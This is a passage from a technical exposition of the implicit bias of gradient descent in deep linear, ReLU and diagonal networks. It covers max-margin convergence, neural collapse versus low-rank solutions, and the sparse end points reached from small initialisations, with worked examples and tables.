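### Low-rank layers with an ordinary predictor

Vardi describes the result as a bias towards minimising the rank of the weight matrices. This bias does not make the predictor simpler, because with one output w is a row vector and has rank at most one whatever the layers are. On the example (2, 1), a network of any depth approaches the same direction as logistic regression, (2, 1), which gives weight to both inputs.

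The formula for the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent w leads to the same solution. With one output, this sum is N‖w‖^(2/N), which increases with ‖w‖ at every depth N, so the shortest separating vector still minimises it.

Rank-one layers change the hidden representations. The product W_l ⋯ W₁ approaches a multiple of u_l ŵᵀ, where ŵ is the max-margin direction. Each hidden layer therefore maps the data close to a single line, and an input's position on that line is its score. Ji and Telgarsky plotted this for a three-layer network trained on two well-separated circles. The circles flattened as they passed through the layers.

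They also trained AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and measured the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm in its dense layers. The measured ratios were much larger than the smallest possible values, which are 1/32 for the 1,024 × 4,096 layer and 1/64 for the 4,096 × 4,096 layer. The theorem does not cover this network because it has nonlinear layers and ten outputs.

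### The margin theorem for homogeneous networks

A more general theorem requires only that the architecture be homogeneous. A network is homogeneous of order N if multiplying θ, the vector of all its weights, by any c > 0 multiplies the output by c^N. Deep linear networks of depth N have this property, and so do networks without bias terms that use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The margin of such a network is its smallest score divided by ‖θ‖^N, and maximising it is equivalent to minimising ‖θ‖² while keeping every score at least 1.

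Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, start from the moment when the summed exponential loss falls below 1, which means that the network classifies every training example correctly. They show that the smoothed margin

log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^N

never decreases from then on under gradient flow. It differs from the true margin by at most log n/‖θ‖^N for n examples, and this gap vanishes as the weights grow. The proof splits the motion of θ into growth along its current direction and turning. Growth alone cannot lower the smoothed margin, and turning strictly raises it.

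Lyu and Li then prove that every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ is, after rescaling, a stationary point of the margin problem. It satisfies

θ = Σ c_n ∇s_n(θ), with c_n ≥ 0, and c_n = 0 wherever s_n(θ) > 1,

where s_n is the score of example n. These are the conditions from logistic regression with the gradient of the score in place of the input. They arise for the same reason, because the examples with the lowest scores dominate the late updates.

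Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction θ/‖θ‖ circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers by showing that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length once the summed loss is below the loss of a single example with score zero. For deep linear networks, their result implies that the normalised layers converge to rank-one matrices and the linear predictor converges to the max-margin direction, without the earlier condition that the support vectors span the space.

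Lyu and Li also found that the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/N)) and ‖θ‖ grows like (log t)^(1/N). These rates also hold for gradient descent with a small constant step size if the network's output is smooth in its weights, as it is in deep linear networks. The norm of w therefore grows like log t at every depth, as in logistic regression, and depth makes the loss fall faster only by a logarithmic factor.

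Individual layers grow more slowly in deeper networks, which delays their approach to rank one. On the example (2, 1), the share of W₁'s squared norm that comes from its unchanging part shrinks like (log t)^(−2/N).

### When a stationary point is a true maximum

The stationarity conditions are necessary for a maximum margin, but they are not sufficient in general, because the constraints on θ are not convex. For a fully connected linear network, a short calculation closes the gap for the predictor. The condition for the first layer is

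W₁ = (W_N ⋯ W₂)ᵀ zᵀ, with z = Σ c_n x_n,

where x_n is again an input multiplied by its label. Multiplying on the left by W_N ⋯ W₂ gives w = ‖W_N ⋯ W₂‖² zᵀ. So w is itself a nonnegative combination of support vectors, which makes it the max-margin solution, as in logistic regression.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that if the training loss falls below 1, a fully connected linear network of any depth represents the best predictor with the least possible total weight in the limit. The layers then have equal norms and aligned singular vectors, so their total squared norm reaches the minimum, N‖w‖^(2/N), and the margin is globally maximal in the space of weights as well.

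The guarantee fails when some connections are missing. Suppose a depth-2 diagonal network has score a₁b₁ + 2a₂b₂ on its only example and starts at a = b = (1, 0). Then a₂ and b₂ have zero gradient and never move, so training approaches the direction a = b = (1, 0). This is a stationary point with score 1 and a sum of squares of 2, but it is not even a local optimum, because changing both vectors to (√(1−ε), √(ε/2)) keeps the score at 1 and lowers the sum to 2 − ε.

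At depth 2, inactive units like this one are the only obstacle to global optimality for linear networks without shared weights. Vardi and colleagues show that the stationary point is a global optimum if every hidden unit has nonzero incoming weights in the limit. This guarantee fails for diagonal networks of depth 3 or more. With the input (1, 1) and all weights starting at 1, symmetry keeps the two coordinates equal. At depth 3, the squared weights then sum to 3.78, compared with 3 if everything is on one coordinate.

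Full connection is not enough for ReLU networks either. Suppose the inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1, and the network has two hidden units. If the first unit is active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither, only the first trains. Its squared weights end up summing to 8, although using one unit for each input would need only about 3.9. Standard random initialisation produces such a start with positive probability. The counterexamples for linear networks use specially chosen starts, and Vardi and colleagues leave open how likely random starts are to reach the same points.

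The weaker guarantee that each layer is optimal given the others holds for linear networks of every architecture, even those with shared weights. Any improvement therefore has to change at least two layers at once. In the diagonal example, a₂ and b₂ are both zero, so raising either one alone leaves the score unchanged.

### The tensor formulation, and training that stops

Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, derive the max-margin result using a formulation that also covers diagonal and convolutional networks. They flatten each layer's weights into a vector v_l and write the output as an array M(x), which is a fixed linear function of the input, multiplied by the weight vectors of all N layers. At depth 2 the output is v₁ᵀM(x)v₂.

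If the network has classified the data correctly and the negative gradient with respect to w converges to a direction u, then the vectors v_l converge in direction to singular vectors of M(u). When M(u) has more than two dimensions, its singular vectors are vectors such that multiplying M(u) by all but one of them gives a multiple of the remaining one.

An array can have many sets of singular vectors, and the theorem does not generally determine which set training reaches. In a fully connected network, the choice does not affect the predictor. At depth 2, for example, every set makes W₁ a multiple of W₂ᵀuᵀ, so w is a multiple of uᵀ. Since u is a combination of support vectors, w has the max-margin direction. For fully connected networks, Yun and colleagues also prove this without assuming that the gradient converges in direction. The conference version of their paper dropped that assumption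 for a class that includes diagonal networks, but they later found an error in the proof and restored the assumption.

These limits do not depend on the initialisation, but the result of finite training does. Yun and colleagues trained two-layer networks on two examples for two million steps, until the loss was about 10⁻⁵ or less, and the direction of w still depended considerably on the initialisation.

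Depth prolongs this dependence. With a balanced start, the part of w outside the span of the training inputs grows like ‖w‖^(1−1/N), so its share of w falls only like ‖w‖^(−1/N). In the example (2, 1) with the exponential loss, suppose w starts at 45° to the max-margin direction. When the loss reaches 10⁻⁵, the remaining angles are as follows.

| Initial norm of the product w | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
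|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8° | 18° | 23° |
| 0.001 | 0.01° | 0.6° | 2.3° |

To end equally close to the max-margin direction at the same loss, a deeper network needs a smaller starting product.

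## Deep networks with many classes, where wide margin and low rank conflict

With one output, the same solution minimises the mean squared Frobenius norm of the layers at every depth. With K outputs, one per class, the product W has several singular values σ, so the depth N affects which solution minimises this mean, Σσ^(2/N).

### The multi-class margin and neural collapse

A classifier with K classes gives each input K scores and predicts the class with the highest one. As in the results on steepest descent, the margin is the smallest gap between the correct class's score and any other, a definition that Lyu and Li share. The cross-entropy loss also depends only on score differences. For an example of class c with scores z, it is

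log(1 + Σ_{j≠c} e^(−(z_c − z_j))),

which is the logistic loss when there are two classes.

The simplest dataset for comparing solutions has one example per class and orthonormal inputs. Column c of W then holds the scores for the example of class c, and every K × K matrix of scores is possible. The multi-class version of Soudry and colleagues' theorem shows that gradient descent on a single layer approaches the direction of the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm among those with margin at least 1. With four classes, each column of this matrix has a correct score a and three others equal to a − 1, so its squared norm is a² + 3(a − 1)², which is smallest at a = ¾. The solution is therefore I − J/4, where J is the all-ones matrix.

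The columns of I − J/4 point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, so they have equal lengths and every pair meets at 109.5°. For K classes, the columns of I − J/K point to the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises the tetrahedron to K − 1 dimensions.

Trained nonlinear classifiers often show this shape too, a pattern that *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) named neural collapse. When training continues after the training error reaches zero, each class's last-layer activations shrink towards their mean, and the class means approach the corners of a regular simplex. Deep neural collapse is the same pattern in earlier layers. In a deep linear network with orthonormal inputs, it means that W is proportional to I − J/K and the layers are balanced.

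### Four classes at rank three and rank two

Another way to separate four classes with margin 1 is to space four unit vectors at right angles around a circle, one per class. The score of class j on an example from class c is the inner product of the vectors for j and c. Each example then scores 1 for its own class, 0 for the two neighbouring classes and −1 for the opposite class.

The simplex matrix I − J/4 is a projection with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 0. The right-angle matrix is XᵀX, where the columns of X are the four unit vectors. Since XXᵀ = 2I, the nonzero singular values of XᵀX are both 2.

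| Depth N | Mean cost of the simplex (3) | Mean cost of right angles (2 · 2^(2/N)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.83 |
| Infinite | 3 | 2 |

The costs would be equal at N ≈ 3.4, so the rank-two solution is cheaper from depth 4 on.

At depth 2, the quantity to minimise is the nuclear norm, and no matrix W with margin 1 has a smaller nuclear norm than the simplex matrix I − J/4, whose nuclear norm is 3. The inner product of W with I − J/4 is a quarter of the sum of the twelve differences between correct and incorrect scores. Each difference is at least 1, so the inner product is at least 3. It is also at most the nuclear norm of W, because no singular value of I − J/4 exceeds 1.

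A rank-one W cannot separate four classes. It has the form uvᵀ, so the scores for each example c are v_c times the same vector u. Example c is classified correctly only if u_c is the strictly largest entry of u when v_c is positive, or the strictly smallest when v_c is negative. At most two classes can meet these conditions.

If W has Frobenius norm 1, the simplex has a wider margin than the right-angle solution, 0.58 compared with 0.35. Depth reverses this order when each layer, rather than W, has norm 1. If a balanced network has r equal nonzero singular values in each layer, each of them is then r^(−1/2), and the nonzero singular values of the product of N layers are r^(−N/2). At depth 4 these are 1/9 for the simplex, which has rank 3, and 1/4 for the right-angle solution, which has rank 2. The simplex needs singular values of 1 to reach margin 1 and the right-angle solution needs 2, so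 their margins are 1/9 and 1/8.

### More classes and greater depth

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analyse this conflict for any number of classes, using cross-entropy without weight decay. Their deep unconstrained features model represents a very flexible network followed by linear layers, and treats the features that enter those layers as free parameters. It is equivalent to a deep linear network with orthonormal inputs. The depth N used below counts the matrix of free features as a layer, so it is one more than the paper's L.

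They prove that neural collapse is not the global optimum of the margin problem at depth 3 with six or more classes, or at depth 4 and above with four or more. The proof compares neural collapse with a cross-polytope, which places the classes in pairs at opposite ends of separate axes. The right-angle solution is the cross-polytope for four classes. For even K, the cross-polytope has K/2 singular values of 2, so its mean cost is (K/2) · 2^(2/N), compared with K − 1 for the simplex.

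Collapse remains a local optimum because no small change to the scores that preserves the margin lowers the objective. Reaching a lower rank requires some singular values to fall all the way to zero.

At large depth, the cost is approximately

rank(W) + (2/N) · Σ log σ,

with the sum over the nonzero singular values. Rank therefore matters first, and the product of the singular values decides among solutions of equal rank. The smallest possible rank is two for any K above 2. In the infinite-depth limit, Garrod and colleagues prove that the best arrangement spaces the classes evenly around a circle. Their proof covers only positive semidefinite score matrices with class vectors of equal length and identical scores within each class.

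These arrangements had already appeared in networks with too few feature dimensions for a simplex. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, defined a softmax code as K unit vectors in d dimensions that maximise the smallest distance from any vector to the convex hull of the others. In two dimensions the vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, and in K − 1 or more dimensions they form a simplex. When K is between d + 2 and 2d, vertices of a cross-polytope are optimal. Their theorem concerns global optima with unit-length features and weights, as the softmax temperature (the number that divides the scores) approaches zero.

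For ten classes, the cost formula gives these values at margin 1:

| Arrangement | Rank | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 6 | N = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cross-polytope | 5 | 10 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Circle | 2 | 52.4 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The circle needs a large weight norm in shallow networks because neighbouring classes are only 36° apart, so the scores must be large to reach margin 1. Codes of other ranks may need a smaller norm than all three at some depths.

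In experiments at depth 11, Garrod and colleagues found evenly spaced classes whenever training converged to rank two. At depth 5, solutions of rank r had nearly the same normalised margin as networks with one hidden layer of width r. This suggests that softmax codes are also optimal at finite depth, though no one has proved it yet. Both experiments used weak weight decay for the first two-thirds of training, so while they provide evidence about the shape of the solutions, they don't show which solution unregularised training selects.

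The optimal shape also does not determine which class goes where. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with two-dimensional features on images of automobiles, cats, dogs and trucks, for which the optimal code is the right-angle arrangement. In all five runs, cats and dogs ended up next to each other.

### Global minima under weight decay

Researchers first found the conflict in networks trained with weight decay. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied ReLU networks trained with squared error, applying weight decay to every layer and to the free features. Their networks have no bias terms, so under neural collapse the class means are orthogonal and the matrix of class means has rank K.

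They constructed a competing solution of lower rank from a graph in which every pair of vertices is joined by an edge. Each class corresponds to an edge, and the intermediate features encode only which two vertices it joins. Ten classes require five vertices, so these layers have rank 5. Squared error requires the outputs to match ten independent label vectors, so the last ReLU must restore the rank to 10. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between class scores, so a purely linear network can fit the classes at low rank.

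The construction has a lower penalised loss than collapse at depth 4 with ten or more classes, and at depth 5 and above with six or more classes. Gradient descent found similar solutions. With ten classes at depth 5, the intermediate layers had ranks between 5 and 8.

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, proved the corresponding result for cross-entropy and linear layers, with the same thresholds as the later theorem without weight decay. They also showed that if the weight-decay coefficient shrinks faster than 1/N, then as depth grows, at most two singular values of the normalised scores at a global minimum stay significant, and the others are zero or shrink at least exponentially.

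Both results describe minimisers of a loss that includes the squared weights, so the formula for that penalty applies directly. Even so, gradient descent often reaches collapse, especially with wide layers or weak weight decay. Garrod and Keating prove that, under weak weight decay, the loss has no direction of negative curvature at some collapsed solutions, so gradient descent has difficulty leaving them. As width grows, the set of weights that produces collapse also gains dimensions faster than the set that produces a solution of lower rank r, by a factor that approaches (K − 1)/r. They offer this count as a heuristic, because gradient descent need not reach a larger set of solutions more often.

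### The path without weight decay

Without weight decay, the margin theorem for homogeneous networks guarantees only that the normalised layers approach stationary points of the margin problem. The simplex and the cross-polytope are both stationary, so which one the network approaches depends on the path of training.

When K is a power of 2, Garrod and colleagues can follow this path exactly from special starts. They build the singular vectors of the scores from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s with orthogonal rows. With balanced layers, gradient flow then changes only the singular values a_i of the product:

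da_i/dt = g_i · a_i^(2−2/N).

The factor g_i depends on the current predictions and is nearly equal for all i while the scores are small. At depth 2, all the singular values therefore start growing at almost the same relative rate, and a smaller correction brings the values closer together. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) proved that this model converges to neural collapse from every initialisation of this type with positive singular values.

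At greater depth, larger singular values have higher relative growth rates. Suppose one singular value starts 1.25 times as large as another, in the paper's rescaled units. If their g_i are equal, the equation gives the following ratios between them when the larger reaches 0.1.

| Larger singular value at the start | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 | 5.6 | 22 |

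A smaller initialisation gives the difference more time to grow. Once the scores are large, g_i favours the smaller singular values and can reverse the trend. Garrod and colleagues prove that the collapse direction is unstable at first and becomes stable once the gap between correct and incorrect scores reaches K(1 − 2/N). With 16 classes at depth 4, that gap is 8, where the loss per example is already about 0.005. By then, training may be heading for a low-rank solution, such as the cross-polytope, which is also stable at large scores.

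In the four-class example, the training path can lead to the solution with the larger weight norm for the same margin. At depth 3, the right-angle solution has a larger norm than the simplex, but training still converges to it if two singular values start equal and more than eight times as large as the third. At depth 4, the right-angle solution has the smaller norm, but if all three singular values start equal, they stay equal and training converges to the simplex.

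In simulations with 16 classes, Garrod and colleagues started the singular values at slightly different sizes with a sum of 10⁻³, and measured the effective rank of the scores at rescaled time 1,000. Averaged over ten runs, the effective rank fell from 15 at depth 2 to about 4 in the deepest networks, the lowest rank that can separate 16 classes from these starting values. At depth 4, the effective rank rose with the initialisation scale, defined here as the size of the product. These are not the final ranks, because they were measured at a fixed time. They also do not reflect equal amounts of training across depths, because the time unit depends on depth.

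Random initialisation favours collapse in wide networks. If every layer has independent Gaussian entries of variance ε²/d, where d is the width, the initial velocity of the scores approaches a multiple of the simplex matrix as ε goes to zero and d to infinity. The singular values then grow almost equally, so there is little difference between them for depth to amplify. This theorem covers only the first instant of training, but in experiments with ten classes at depth 4, wider networks also had a higher effective rank after 200,000 epochs.

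Garrod and colleagues saw similar trends in nonlinear networks trained without weight decay. They attached ReLU layers to a ResNet-20 and trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With one added layer, the class-mean scores had an effective rank of about 9, as collapse predicts for ten classes. Adding more layers lowered the rank, especially on MNIST, and widening the layers generally raised it.

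## Diagonal networks trained on squared loss

In a diagonal network, each coordinate of the predictor w is a product of its own N weights, so the coordinates affect one another only through their shared training error. This lets us compute where training ends at every initialisation scale, not only at the small scale that led to the sparse solution in the opening problem.

### The formula for two layers

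Most papers write w_i = u_i² − v_i² and start each individual weight u_i and v_i at α, so w starts at zero. The subtraction lets w_i take either sign. Since u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v), this is the product model of the opening section in other coordinates, with the two factors starting at 2α and 0. Training from scale α here therefore ends at the same point as training from scale 2α in that section.

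Let g_i be the derivative of half the summed squared error with respect to w_i. Gradient flow gives

du_i/dt = −2u_i g_i and dv_i/dt = 2v_i g_i.

Each weight grows or shrinks at a relative rate that does not depend on its own size. If s_i is −4 times the integral of g_i over time, then u_i = α e^(s_i/2) and v_i = α e^(−s_i/2), so

w_i = α²(e^(s_i) − e^(−s_i)) = 2α² sinh(s_i).

The vector g is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its residual, so s is also a linear combination of the inputs. The hyperbolic sine then converts s into w, whereas in ordinary linear regression initialised at zero, w is itself a linear combination of the inputs.

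This is enough to identify the end point. Woodworth and colleagues look for a function Q whose gradient at w is s. Inverting the formula gives s_i = arcsinh(w_i/2α²), and integrating gives

Q(w) = α² Σ q(w_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

Because Q is convex, a vector that fits the data minimises Q among all such vectors if the gradient of Q at that vector is a linear combination of the inputs. So if gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the solution with the smallest Q.

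When α is large, every w_i/α² is small and q(z) is close to z²/4. Q is then proportional to Σw_i², and training finds the solution of least Euclidean norm. When α is small,

Q(w) ≈ log(1/α²) · Σ|w_i| + Σ|w_i|(log|w_i| − 1).

The first sum dominates as α goes to zero, so training approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. For intermediate values of α, *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) matches Q to a norm with an exponent between 1 and 2.

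### How small the start must be

The next table gives the end points for the opening equation and for a second equation whose two input coefficients are nearly equal. For both equations, (1, 0) is the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

| α (single weights) | 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 | 1.1w₁ + w₂ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) | (0.548, 0.497) |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) | (0.615, 0.423) |
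| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | (0.711, 0.318) |
| 10⁻¹¹ | (1.000, 10⁻¹¹) | (0.991, 0.010) |

An initialisation of 0.01 is small for the first equation but not for the second. In the first, s is a multiple of (2, 1), so s₂ is half of s₁. When w₁ reaches about 1, e^(s₁) is about 1/α², so e^(s₂) is about 1/α and w₂ is about α² · (1/α) = α.

In the second equation, s is a multiple of (1.1, 1), and the same calculation gives w₂ ≈ α^(2−2/1.1) = α^0.18. For α = 0.01, this estimate is 0.43, but the actual value is 0.32 because w₂ supplies part of the fit and w₁ stops short of 1. Reducing w₂ to 0.01 requires α to be about 10⁻¹¹, so each product u_i² starts at about 10⁻²².

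The expansion of Q explains why the approach is slow. Putting an amount t on the second coordinate, and adjusting the first to keep the fit, raises the sum of absolute values by only t/11. The other term in Q falls when the total is spread over more coordinates, and for small t it falls steeply, like t log t. The small difference in the sums gains weight only through the factor log(1/α²), which grows very slowly as α shrinks.

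The sum can be misleading here. At α = 0.01 it is 1.029, within 3% of the minimum, but nearly a third of it comes from a coordinate that is zero in the sparse solution.

Woodworth and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the sum to come within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. For the second equation and ε = 0.01, it requires α ≤ e^(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. This is far stricter than necessary, since the exact formula gives a sum within 1% of the minimum at about α = 10⁻⁵. But they also show that with d inputs, α must be as small as d^(−c/ε), for some constant c, for Q to be nearly proportional to the sum of absolute values in every direction. The Euclidean limit is much easier to approach. For the second equation, their condition guarantees a squared norm within 1% of the minimum at α = 18.

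The distance the weights travel does not explain the bias, even in this model. In ordinary linear regression, gradient flow finds the solution whose weights lie nearest to their starting values, but here it can find a different one. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty that minimising the distance travelled by u and v would imply. It has the same two limits as Q but is a different function, and it approaches the sum of absolute values at a polynomial rate in α. For the second equation at α = 0.01, the solution with the nearest weights has w₂ ≈ 0.01, while gradient flow gives w₂ = 0.32.

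### Depth three and beyond

At depth N the corresponding model is w_i = u_i^N − v_i^N, again with every weight starting at α. The equation du_i/dt = −N u_i^(N−1) g_i no longer gives exponential growth when N is above 2. Instead, u_i^(−(N−2)) changes at the rate N(N − 2)g_i, and solving for w_i gives

w_i = α^N [(1 − σ_i)^(−N/(N−2)) − (1 + σ_i)^(−N/(N−2))],

where σ_i is −N(N − 2)α^(N−2) times the integral of g_i. The vector σ is again a combination of the inputs, but each entry must stay between −1 and 1, because w_i becomes infinite at either end.

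For the second equation at depth 3, σ is a multiple of (1.1, 1). When w₁ is near 1, σ₁ is just below 1 and σ₂ is just below 0.91. Since σ₂ is a fixed distance from the value at which w₂ would become infinite, w₂ is only about (11α)³ for very small α. At depth 2, both coordinates grow exponentially at nearly the same rate, so they take a long time to separate.

The next table shows how much remains on w₂ at each depth. To make the comparison fair, each initial product u_i^N has the same size at every depth, rather than the individual weights.

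| Initial product | w₂ at depth 2 | w₂ at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.32 | 0.042 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.23 | 0.001 |

At depth 3, initial weights of 0.024 are small enough to bring w₂ down to 0.01, compared with 10⁻¹¹ at depth 2. These larger initial weights do not shorten training. If the gradient kept its initial value, u₁ would take 10.4 units of time to grow from 10⁻¹¹ to 1 at depth 2, and 11.0 units to grow from 0.024 to 1 at depth 3.

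Woodworth and colleagues proved that the limit as α goes to zero is the smallest sum of absolute values at every depth. The least sum of squared weights that can produce w would suggest a different answer, since at depth N it is N · Σ|w_i|^(2/N). The two criteria can disagree. Take the equations

w₁ + 0.4w₃ = 0.4 and w₂ + 0.4w₃ = 0.4,

which have the solutions (0.4, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sums of absolute values are 0.8 and 1, so training from a small start approaches the first. At depth 3 the least squared weights are 3.26 and 3, so weight decay, when it is weak enough to leave the fit almost exact, favours the second.

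The power 2/N does occur in the function that training minimises, but with a minus sign. For models restricted to positive coordinates, w_i = u_i^N, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, write this function, which they take from earlier work by Chou and co-authors, as

α^(−(N−2)) · Σ w_i − (N/2) · Σ w_i^(2/N).

As α shrinks, the coefficient of the plain sum goes to infinity while that of the power term stays fixed. Dividing by the first coefficient leaves Σw_i plus a correction of order α^(N−2). At depth 2 the correction is of order 1/log(1/α), so the sparse limit requires a much smaller α. Because of the minus sign, the power term favours spreading the predictor over several coordinates, the opposite of its effect in weight decay. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut also extend the end-point theorem to gradient descent and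 stochastic gradient descent with finite steps, which shift the effective starting point.

### Balance between two layers

The form u² − v² ties the input and output weights of each hidden unit together. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) untie them in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, so that the size of the initial product can vary separately from the relative size of the two layers, which they call the shape of the initialisation. Their model has two hidden units for each input, which both start with weights a and b and contribute to w_i with opposite signs. Gradient flow then minimises a function of the same form as Q, with a² + b² in place of 2α².

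The transition between the kernel and rich regimes therefore depends on a² + b² and not on the product ab, although ab is what Azulay and colleagues call the scale. For a given product, a² + b² is smallest when the two weights are equal, so a balanced start comes closest to the sparse limit. On the opening equation, two starts with the same product of 10⁻⁴ lead to very different solutions:

- a = b = 0.01 ends at (0.995, 0.010)
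- a = 1, b = 10⁻⁴ ends at (0.811, 0.379)

The second end point is close to the dense solution (0.8, 0.4). If b shrinks while a stays at 1, the product goes to zero but the end point does not become sparse.

Differences in initial scale between coordinates have less effect at depth 2. If the weights for input i start at c_i α, with c_i fixed, Woodworth and colleagues show that the large-α limit minimises Σw_i²/c_i², while the small-α limit still minimises the unweighted sum Σ|w_i|. The c_i drop out for small α because each only adds a constant to log(1/α²), and that constant becomes negligible relative to the logarithm as α goes to zero. Pesme and Flammarion (2023) point out in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* that if the starting weights are different powers of α, the logarithms differ by a factor and the limit minimises a weighted sum of absolute values.

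### One coordinate at a time

The hyperbolic sine also determines the training path. The ratio c_i = s_i / log(1/α²) starts at zero. While c_i is between −1 and 1, w_i is roughly of size α^(2(1−|c_i|)), which goes to zero as α does. w_i can be of order 1 only when c_i reaches 1 or −1.

For the opening equation, the first counter rises twice as fast as the second. When it reaches 1, w₁ jumps to 1 and the residual vanishes, so the second counter stops at ½ and w₂ has size α. For the equation with coefficients 1.1 and 1, the second counter stops at 0.91, so w₂ has size α^0.18, as found above.

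Pesme and Flammarion turned this picture into a theorem about the whole path at depth 2. They speed up time by a factor of log(1/α), since otherwise the weights would stay at zero for ever in the limit. The path of w then converges to a sequence of jumps between resting points, except at the moments of the jumps. Three rules determine the sequence:

- Each counter moves continuously, at a speed proportional to −g_i, and never leaves the interval from −1 to 1.
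- If a counter is strictly inside the interval, its coordinate is zero.
- A coordinate can be positive only if its counter is at 1, and negative only if its counter is at −1.

A coordinate's counter cannot move while the coordinate is nonzero, so g_i is zero. Each resting point therefore minimises the loss over the coordinates that are nonzero there. Until the data are fitted, each resting point is a saddle point of the loss as a function of u and v, so this is an example of saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

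Active coordinates can also return to zero. One of Pesme and Flammarion's examples has its minimum at (−0.2, 2) and saddle points at (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 1.6). A loss with these points is ½(a² + 0.4ab + 0.1b²), where a = w₁ + 0.2 and b = w₂ − 2. Let each counter i change at rate −g_i in rescaled time.

1. At the origin, the counters rise at speeds 0.2 and 0.16. The first gets to 1 at time 5, and w jumps to (0.2, 0).
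2. The second counter, now at 0.8, rises at speed 0.12 and arrives at 1 at time 6.7. Jumping to the minimum would make w₁ negative, which requires its counter to be at −1 when it is still at 1. With both coordinates restricted to nonnegative values, the loss is smallest at (0, 1.6), so w₁ switches off.
3. The first counter falls from 1 to −1 at speed 0.12, which takes until time 23.3. Only then does w jump to (−0.2, 2).

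At each step, the general algorithm finds the next counter to hit an end of the interval, then minimises the loss over the coordinates whose counters are at an end, keeping each coordinate to its allowed signs. Pesme and Flammarion prove that the loss falls at every jump and that the last resting point is the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. The algorithm takes at most 2^d steps for d inputs. The theorem assumes only that the data are in general position, which holds with probability one for data from a continuous distribution.

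The algorithm is close to the standard method for computing the path of the Lasso, which is regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute values. But the Lasso solution depends on the current gradient, while the counters accumulate gradients over all of training. As a result, the Lasso solution changes continuously with the penalty, whereas the training path jumps. Burger and co-authors had already published the same algorithm in 2013 for recovering sparse signals, without connecting it to neural networks.

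If the inputs are nearly orthogonal on small sets of coordinates and the target w* is sparse, with nonzero entries of clearly different sizes, the corresponding coordinates switch on from largest to smallest, at rescaled times close to 1/|w*_i|, and none switches off. In general the order is not greedy. Pesme and Flammarion note that repeatedly following the direction of steepest negative curvature would reproduce orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that can miss the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

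Their theorem does not give the rate at which the jumps emerge as α shrinks. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth: How Incremental Learning Drives Generalization*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) derived how small the initialisation must be in a simpler model, where each coordinate w_i = u_i^N has its own positive target and the coordinates do not interact. They call learning incremental if the coordinate with the larger target gets most of the way there before the other has moved much. When the targets are close together, this requires the initial w_i to be exponentially small at depth 2, but only polynomially small at depth 3 or more.

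Suppose two coordinates have targets 1.1 and 1, and the first must be 90% learned before the second is 10% learned. Solving their equations shows that the initial product can be at most about 4 × 10⁻²¹ at depth 2 and 9 × 10⁻⁵ at depth 3. Separate jumps are therefore much more likely to be visible in a deeper model at ordinary initialisation scales.

### Unequal starts in deeper networks

From depth 3 on, fixed ratios between the starting weights still matter in the limit. A weight that starts at cα reaches ordinary size in a time proportional to log(1/α) + log(1/c) at depth 2, but proportional to 1/(cα) at depth 3, where the constant c changes the time by a factor instead of adding a term to it.

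In July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out the consequences for generic starts, in which every weight begins at α times its own fixed number. They explain the result with a single coordinate of a three-layer network, w = abc. While all the coordinates are still small, the residuals hardly change, so the weights obey

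da/dt = bcV, db/dt = acV and dc/dt = abV,

with a constant V that measures how strongly the input correlates with the labels. The differences a² − c² and b² − c² stay constant. Let c be the smallest of the three weights in absolute value, and let a and b have the same sign. Writing c = αx and the two constants as α²μ₁² and α²μ₂² gives

dx/dt = αV √(x² + μ₁²) √(x² + μ₂²).

If V is positive, the time for x to grow from its starting value x₀ to infinity is D⁺/(αV), where

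D⁺ = ∫ dx / (√(x² + μ₁²) √(x² + μ₂²)), from x₀ to infinity.

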